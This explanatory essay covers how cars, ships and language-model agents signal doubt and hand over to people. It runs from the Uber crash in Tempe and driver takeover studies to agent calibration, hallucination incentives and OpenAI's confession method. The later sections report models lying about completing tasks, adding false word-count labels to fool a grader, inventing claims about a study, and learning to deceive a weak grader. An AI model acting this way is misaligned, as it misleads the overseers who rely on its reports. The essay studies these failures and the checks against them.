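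Under Regulation 157, taking hold of the wheel during a transition demand switches the system off only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance by checking that their eyes are on the road or the mirrors. But a camera that tracks the driver's eyes can't establish whether the driver has understood what is happening. A driver can also take over by deliberately steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. After the handover, the car may help with steering and gradually reduce that help.

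### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV testing Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

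| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified the object as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Changed the classification to "other" and treated the object as stationary |
| 4.2 | Changed it back to "vehicle" |
| About 3.9 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
| 2.6 | Changed it to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | Changed it to "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around it |
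| 1.2 | Changed it to "bicycle", now fully in the car's path, and recognised an emergency |
| 0.2 | Began to slow the car gently and sounded an alert |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel, which switched the system off |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, partly because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly treated someone walking steadily across the road as a new object.

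Uber's engineers deliberately built in the one-second delay between 1.2 and 0.2 seconds before impact. They worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason, so the system held back emergency braking while it checked the hazard. The operator was supposed to step in if necessary, but got no alert during that second. When the alert sounded, the car was less than 4 metres from Herzberg.

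The operator looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because they were distracted by a mobile phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its operators poorly and lacking measures against complacency.

The repeated changes of classification were a sign of doubt, available inside the system for more than 5 seconds. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (19.7 metres per second), and hard braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in about 28 metres. An alert based on these changes 4.2 seconds before impact would have given the operator 2.8 seconds to start braking, which is close to the average takeover time in the 2019 meta-analysis. An alert at 2.6 seconds would have left only 1.2 seconds.

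An early alert could have saved Herzberg's life, though a distracted operator might well have needed longer than average to respond. But the software's classifications probably also keep changing for bushes, signs and plastic bags, and an operator who got an alert for each of them would soon stop responding. A narrower rule might have worked better, such as an alert for any object near the car's path that the software can't identify consistently. The car could also have slowed a little at the first sign of doubt without involving the operator. Uber later removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes. The company said that in a simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

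### When no request comes

The Uber system eventually recognised the emergency, but in a silent failure the car misses the hazard or plans a path that conflicts with it, and issues no takeover request. Level 2 drivers are supposed to catch such failures by watching the road.

Drivers may fail to take over in time even when they are watching the road. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to react to an object in its lane, either a stationary car or a large garbage bag. Twenty-one drivers hit it, although they were looking at it. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers who crashed had expected the car to deal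 with the object, so the half hour of faultless driving had apparently influenced them more than the instructions.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested whether drivers would catch more silent failures if they could see what the car had detected and where it meant to go. Forty-eight experienced drivers aged 23 to 42 sat in a moving simulator while the car drove a city route at level 2, for half of them by day and for half at night. Each driver met six hazards that the car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and got no alert. The drivers were in four groups of 12:

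- One group had no extra display.
- Another saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected.
- Another saw a green line showing the car's planned path for the next 3 to 5 seconds.
- The last group saw both the boxes and the line.

When the car missed a hazard, the hazard had no box or the green line ran straight through it, so a driver who noticed the mismatch could take over.

Drivers took over in time in 186 of the 218 events in the analysis, or 85%, with an average of 1.1 seconds to spare. They had about a second more when the hazard was in plain view than when something hid it at first, and about 0.6 seconds less at night. The displays had no significant direct effect on whether or how early drivers took over.

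Wang and colleagues found an indirect effect instead. Drivers who saw the boxes rated their awareness of the situation about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale than those without a display, and drivers with higher ratings took over successfully more often. The team's conclusion that displays help by improving awareness is plausible, but drivers gave the ratings after each event, and someone who had just avoided a crash might report higher awareness for that reason alone.

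Compared with no display, the green line raised drivers' trust in the car by about 16 points on a scale from 0 to 91, and the line and boxes together raised it by about 21. This effect is more worrying because the car they were supervising failed six times in one drive. The combined display also produced lower awareness ratings than the boxes alone, perhaps because it gave drivers too much to look at.

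The groups were so small that the study had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the displays, so the lack of a direct effect doesn't show that the displays are useless. The drivers had also practised on a silent failure, which probably made them more alert than ordinary owners. The team counted a takeover as soon as a driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake a tenth of the way down, and did not measure how well anyone drove afterwards. The paper's statistics also show lower awareness at night, but its discussion describes awareness as higher.

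### Showing uncertainty all the time

A car could also display its confidence continuously, so that drivers start watching the road before the car asks them to take over. Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*. Fifty-nine Swedish drivers supervised an automated car in simulated snow, and one group saw a continuous display of how well the car could cope. On average, that group took control faster when necessary, although they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less.

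In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (2013), Beller, Heesen and Vollrath showed 28 drivers a symbol of an uncertain face whenever the automation was uncertain. When the automation then failed, drivers who had seen the symbol reacted with more time left before a collision.

Kunze and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, displayed uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number beside it. Drivers adjusted how often they looked at the road to the level of uncertainty, and their takeovers were safer. But the display significantly increased their workload and made them worse at the visual task they were doing in the meantime. Some people who use level 3 cars so that they can work or read may not put up with a display that needs regular glances. For information given during the takeover itself, Weaver and DeLucia's meta-analysis found that the kinds of support researchers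 had tried so far did not affect performance.

All these displays depend on the car's confidence falling before the car fails. Researchers can arrange this in a simulator, but a real car that makes an error with high confidence would show a steady heartbeat until it crashed. A detector for unfamiliar inputs would catch only some of these cases. Wang's boxes help here because a missing box is visible even when the car's confidence is high. However, a missing box is harder for the driver to notice than a flashing light.

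### Remote operators of cars and ships

Some vehicles hand over to a remote operator. An operator who only answers a driverless taxi's requests for help doesn't have to respond within seconds, because the car can wait. Waiting cars can block streets, though, as they did in the San Francisco power cut. Driving a moving car remotely is much more demanding. If the video and commands take a total of 0.3 seconds to travel, a car at 50 km/h moves about 4 metres before it can respond to what the operator sees. The operator also can't feel the car braking or hear the traffic around it.

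Ships move more slowly, but their operators take longer to respond. Christensen and colleagues cite early experiments with highly automated inland vessels in which operators could be expected to need more than 20 seconds to take over, even in simple situations. Surveys about conventional merchant ships suggest that taking over can require several minutes, partly because someone may have to walk to the controls. In another study they cite, operators did worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one, and having 20 seconds to respond instead of 60 made a clear difference. The effect of supervising more vessels matters commercially because companies hope to have one person supervise many.

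*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) found that, in research on autonomous ships, unsafe actions by operators are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. Under the International Maritime Organization's draft code for autonomous ships, a ship that leaves the conditions it can handle must enter a predefined fallback state and notify the operator, who must be able to take control immediately. The ship may not change its voyage plan without approval.

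Christensen and colleagues had their boat's AI model choose a cautious path for this interval. They found that models that answered in under 10 seconds kept most of the slower models' understanding of the scene, so the boat could start acting on its choice well before a typical operator was ready. They also studied the handover screen with five participants, which is enough to find confusing features but far too few to establish how long operators need to take over.

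### When to ask

A designer can have the system wait to request help until the need is almost certain. Few of these requests will be unnecessary, so people are likely to keep taking them seriously. But checking whether help is needed takes up some of the time a person has to respond, and in Tempe it took up nearly all of it. A late request is easiest to justify when the driver is already watching the road, though Victor's experiment shows that even such drivers may not be ready to act.

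Asking early gives people more time, but many of the requests will turn out to be unnecessary. Each unnecessary request interrupts the driver and weakens their response to the next. The designer can reduce these effects by having the car first ask the driver to watch the road, then demand a takeover only if the problem gets worse. If the first message is a false alarm, the driver loses a few seconds of reading instead of having to drive for no reason. Drivers may still learn to ignore that message, and if a level 3 car sends it every few minutes, they in practice have to supervise it like a level 2 car.

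The third option is for the car to make itself safe without help. Only this option works if the driver is asleep or ill, and it doesn't depend on guessing how long a person will need to take over. But a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard to everyone behind it, and a ship in a strong current may have no safe way to stop. The system also needs enough working sensors and brakes to carry out the manoeuvre.

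For level 3 cars, the best arrangement is probably the one in Regulation 157, where the car signals the driver to take over but can stop safely if the driver doesn't. A driver who is slow to take over then usually causes an awkward stop instead of a crash. Designers can add an early message where the system can predict when it will reach its limits.

None of the three designs helps with a silent failure, because a car that hasn't detected a problem won't alert anyone or begin to stop. A separate braking system with its own sensors and software can still react. The Volvo in Tempe had one, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the company's own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with the braking system active. According to the NTSB, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed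 to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three.

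## How language-model agents report doubt and failure

In Tempe, the software's doubt never reached the operator. A language model, a learned system that produces text, can put its doubt into words. Many people now use such models as agents, which work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The operator may read only the agent's final report and so miss any doubts or failures it leaves out.

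### The signals a model can give

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a low probability for the chosen token can signal doubt. But these probabilities reflect wording as well as content. If a model is equally likely to begin its answer with "Paris" or "It's Paris", neither opening gets more than 50%, although there is no doubt about the city. Developers of closed models also often withhold the token probabilities.

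The other signals need no access to the model's internals. A user can ask for a confidence figure or ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. The model may also refuse to answer or ask the user a question.

Researchers compare these signals by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three small models on factual questions. A measure based on the first token of the answer had an average AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for agreement in meaning across repeated answers and 0.70 for stated confidence.

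The order was different for larger models doing long research tasks. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the confidence an agent stated at the end averaged an AUC of 0.85 and beat every token-probability measure for all five models on all three question sets. This is probably because stated confidence can reflect the evidence the agent has gathered, while the token probabilities of a long final text mostly reflect its wording.

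Stated confidence also carries information that token probabilities lack. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested how well each predicts whether a model will mark a wrong answer as correct when asked to check it. Stated confidence had an AUC of 0.74, while token probabilities did no better than chance.

### Stated confidence in recent models

The most recent figures come from an unusual task, naming the author of a text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) compared each model's stated confidence with how often it was right.

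| Model | Right answers | Average stated confidence | Wrong answers stated at 80% or more, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.9% | 14.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.7% | 23.0% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 22.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% | 43% | 5.1% |

Opus 5.5 was usually wrong, but its stated confidence helped identify which answers were right. It stated a confidence of 25% or more for 18% of its answers, and 76% of those were right. Gemini 4 Carbon, which was right about as often overall, stated that level of confidence for 29% of its answers, and only 53% of those were right.

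*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* tested models on a more ordinary office task, answering finance questions from a folder of documents. GPT-5.6-sol, a slightly older model, was badly overconfident. When the folder held only the relevant documents, it gave all 123 of its answers at 90% confidence or higher, with an average of 98.5%, and 83% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 94.5% confidence on the answers it gave at 90% or higher, and 95% of those were right. With irrelevant documents added, Fable 5 became slightly overconfident too. The study's automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, so the gap between GPT-5.6-sol's confidence and its accuracy is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

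ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both scored 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, and if it had stated exactly that figure for every question it would have scored 0.143, so its confidence did help to separate right answers from wrong ones.

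A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Models tended to state 25% for these, which suggests that they can express ignorance when asked for a number. Refusals were a much worse sign of doubt, because most came on questions about the exact words of well-known books, and most of those refusals were about copyright.

Agreement across repeated answers can also mislead, because a model may make the same mistake every time. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 students on a graduate course asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models science and mathematics questions, repeating each question 50 times. For 77% of the science questions, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1's answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. A smaller version was about as accurate, but its answers were less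 consistent. These models are old, though a smaller check on three Claude models from late 2025 and 2026 found a similar pattern.

### Why guessing pays

A "hallucination" is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, argues that common tests encourage models to hallucinate.

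The paper's account begins with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the paper's mathematics predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know" instead, so the first stage alone doesn't explain why models keep guessing.

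"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes models' tendency to guess rather than admit doubt to the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Even a random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

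Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first model answers "I don't know" 30 times and scores 70. The second model guesses all 30 and scores 77.5 on average, so it ranks higher even though it gives an average of 22.5 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, set by a confidence threshold t that the instructions state openly. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

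p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above the threshold. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2, apparently a mistake.) A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. Under this rule, the guessing model's score in the example drops from 77.5 to 10, while the cautious model's stays at 70.

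The logic is the same as for setting an alarm threshold. The team wants to add the rule to the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if all the other benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

The mathematics is sound, but it describes what a perfect test-taker would do and doesn't measure how much of the hallucination in real models comes from benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash differ greatly in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy, even though their developers face the same public benchmarks. This suggests that a developer's training choices matter a lot too.

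A penalty also works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points. A model that is 98% confident but right 82% of the time would answer every question and lose an average of 0.8 points on each. Training with the penalty might correct this overconfidence, but adding the penalty to a test would only reveal it.

An answer of "I don't know" also leaves out how confident the model was. A lawyer may need 95% confidence and someone planning a pub quiz only 60%, but neither can tell from a bare refusal how close the model came to the level they need. Kalai and colleagues accept that the best penalty depends on the use, and that dividing answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is too simple.

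*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which came out two months earlier, changes the training reward instead of the test. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is y − (q − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and (q − y)² is the Brier penalty. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². A 25% guess labelled as 25% scores about 0.06 on average, while the same guess labelled as certain scores −0.5. The model also can't gain by giving answers it is sure are wrong, because these earn nothing. In the paper's experiments, this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy. The result supports the general idea that incentives matter, but the experiments didn't test whether changing public benchmarks would have the same effect.

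### Doubt during long tasks

Ideally, an agent that works for hours would signal trouble early, just as a car should request a takeover before it reaches a hazard. Li and colleagues tested whether agents can do this by giving open-weight models difficult questions to research on the web. The models could make up to 80 searches or page visits per question and had to state their confidence at every step.

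Only the final confidence figure was informative. Halfway through a task, no signal had an average AUC above 0.60, and even at 90% of the way all were below 0.70. Combining several signals did not help. This seems to be mainly because agents often drop one line of search and start another, so confidence stated at the fifth step may refer to an approach the agent has abandoned by the tenth. On the hardest set of web questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such change, and the average was 8.5. Confidence was almost unrelated to the outcome before the last change and moderately related afterwards.

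Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their experiments than intervening partway. This approach suits research, where a failed run wastes only time and money, but restarting would come too late if the agent had already deleted files or emailed customers.

Even a final estimate of whether a solution is correct can be nearly useless. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

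| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The reviewers did better when the instructions told them to look for bugs. In one case, a reviewer that was asked whether a failed one-line fix was correct put the chance at 85%. A reviewer that was asked to find problems noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and put the chance that the fix was correct at 25%. Across all the models, the share of failed solutions that got an estimate of 70% or more dropped from 72% to 45%.

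Part of this improvement came from the models becoming more pessimistic about all solutions. For the GPT model, the bug-hunting instructions lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount, so they didn't help distinguish good solutions from bad ones. For the other two models, the estimates fell more for bad solutions, but with only 100 tasks this could be chance. Estimates made during a task usually fell as the agent progressed, but they fell by about the same amount whether the agent went on to complete the task or fail.

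Final confidence may have worked so much better for web research because the answers are easier to check. A researcher looking for an obscure person can often check a candidate against every clue in the question. The agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study couldn't run the tests that decided whether a fix worked, and a plausible fix can break in ways that aren't visible in the code. If this explanation is right, an agent's confidence is most trustworthy when the agent has some way to check its result.

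### Failures left out of the report

The coding agents in that study apparently didn't detect their mistakes, so more honest reporting can't fix the problem. The equivalent in an aircraft would be a fault that no sensor detects. An agent may also have evidence that it failed and leave it out of its report, as if an aircraft's computers detected a fault but didn't announce it. Better error detection may not fix this second problem.

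When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it acknowledged that models may learn to lie about completing a task because lying can earn a high reward in training. OpenAI found deception in 4.8% of responses from an earlier model, o3, and 2.1% of those from GPT-5 with its reasoning mode on, in a large sample of conversations representative of real ChatGPT use.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a model that was asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. In its chain of thought, the working text it produces before answering, the model wrote that the counts might not be exact. It then wrote the letter with "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as though it had counted the words. The labels were false, but they could fool a grader that was bad at counting.

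Other cases are harder to classify. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* was prepared with help from Fable 5, which produced accurate tables of results and three false claims about how the study worked, all in the same tone. When the author checked the documents and challenged the claims, the model said it had made them up. This admission doesn't show that the model had detected the errors earlier, since it could have reached the same conclusion from the challenge itself.

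OpenAI proposes a second output, called a confession, to reveal failures that a model would otherwise leave unreported. After answering, the model receives a request to list every instruction the answer should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by reporting that it cheated.

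A model could still try to fool the second grader, which scores the confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually easier. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a genuine solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the first grader, so the trick has the higher expected reward. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the second grader half the time. But the model can easily prove that it cheated by pointing to the trick, so an honest confession has the higher expected reward if the second grader accepts it more than half the time.

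OpenAI tested this by training a model with a weak grader for both its main answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the grader in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly all its failures. In a wider set of tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, a version of GPT-5 misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in, say, 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour.

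Nearly all the missing confessions came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. Confessions therefore seem to work fairly well when the model has the evidence, but much less well otherwise. They also come after the fact. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer honestly about the rules it is asked about but fail to report a problem nobody thought to ask about. Reading the chain of thought can reveal such problems. In Barak and colleagues' early comparisons, a monitoring program often did worse when given the confession than when given the chain of thought, although some of those tests looked for subtle influences on an answer rather than wrongdoing.

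Operators need a check that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment to catch errors the agent has not detected. For example, a programmer can run tests the agent didn't write, and a company can compare the agent's claim to have sent 40 invoices with the mail server's record. Such checks also catch an agent that hides a failure, so they are probably the better choice wherever someone can build them. Confessions are more useful for work that is hard to check from outside.

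### When agents stop to ask

An agent can avoid some failures by asking the user a question first. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often Claude Code, the company's programming agent, did this, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

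Anthropic treats this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty. That is plausible, but complex tasks also involve more decisions that belong to the user. The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), and ask for passwords or access (12%). Many of these stops would be reasonable even if the agent had no doubt about its own work.

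The study also doesn't show whether the questions came at the right moments. Anthropic didn't count the mistakes that a question would have prevented or the questions that were needless, so the study has no equivalent of an alarm's hit rate or false-alarm rate. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong times or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as a planning mode may affect the results. It used Claude itself to classify the reasons because privacy rules kept its staff from reading the conversations.

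New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they seem to have moved from approving every step to watching for trouble. A well-timed question from the agent matters more for these users because they no longer check each action beforehand. But someone who runs many agents at once could face the same backlog as Waymo's remote staff.

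### How doubt gets lost between components

Many agent systems divide the work among components. One writes a search query, another runs it, a third picks out the evidence and a fourth writes the answer. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that doubt often disappears between components because each passes on only its result.

Suppose the first component is choosing between three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, and in another 36%, 34% and 30%. It sends the first query both times, so later components can't tell from the query alone whether the choice was clear or nearly a tie. They can still notice that the search results look weak, but they can't recover the alternatives that the first component nearly chose. The paper uses the term "confidence laundering" for later components treating an uncertain choice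 as reliable because it arrives in a clean and valid format.

This argument needs no experiment, because it follows from the fact that different states can produce the same output. The hydrogen-leak system lost the disagreement among its networks in the same way. The argument doesn't establish how much harm this does in practice, and the paper offers little evidence on that.

The main experiment used one small model, Qwen-1.5B, which answered questions using web searches. The researchers ran each question 20 times and counted the model as uncertain if its answers varied widely in meaning. They then tested how well a second program could identify the uncertain cases from different kinds of handover.

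| What the second program received | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.62 | 70% |
| The answer and an uncertainty score | 0.67 | 77% |
| The answer and a written description of the doubt | 0.79 | 79% |
| The answer and data from inside the model | 0.87 | 89% |

The results fit the argument, and Shi and colleagues conclude that components should pass on some of the model's internal data. But the test measured whether the second program could detect uncertainty, not whether this led to better decisions or fewer wrong answers. The accuracy figures should also be compared with a baseline. By the paper's strict definition, about 79% of the questions counted as highly uncertain. If the same definition applied here, a program that always answered "uncertain" would have matched the accuracy of the written description. Another chart shows that several larger models were less overconfident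 when they received an uncertainty signal, but the paper doesn't describe how that test worked.

Internal data is also hard to use, because the receiving component must be able to read it and many companies don't give access to it. A written note is less complete, but it works between any two models and people can read it too. In the query example, the note could be as short as "two other queries were almost as likely". The AUC figures suggest that such a note preserves more information than a single score, perhaps because it can include the reason for the doubt.

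### How people read a model's doubt

When a language model gives a person an answer, the person tends to be more confident in it than they should be. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) reports experiments in which people read models' answers with explanations and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated the models' accuracy. Their judgments also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

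The researchers then reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, which narrowed both gaps. So at least part of the problem was that the model's default wording didn't convey useful information it had about its own uncertainty. But rewording helps only if the model's internal confidence is reliable. If a model is 98% confident but 82% accurate, matching its wording to its confidence would only make people trust it more.

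The wording of doubt also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of the wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

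These were short experiments, and people who see the same phrase in every answer would probably learn to ignore it, as operators do with an alarm that is usually false. A phrase like "I'm not sure" also doesn't show which part of a long answer is doubtful. If an agent has changed 30 files but couldn't test two of them, naming those two would help its user more than a general statement of doubt.
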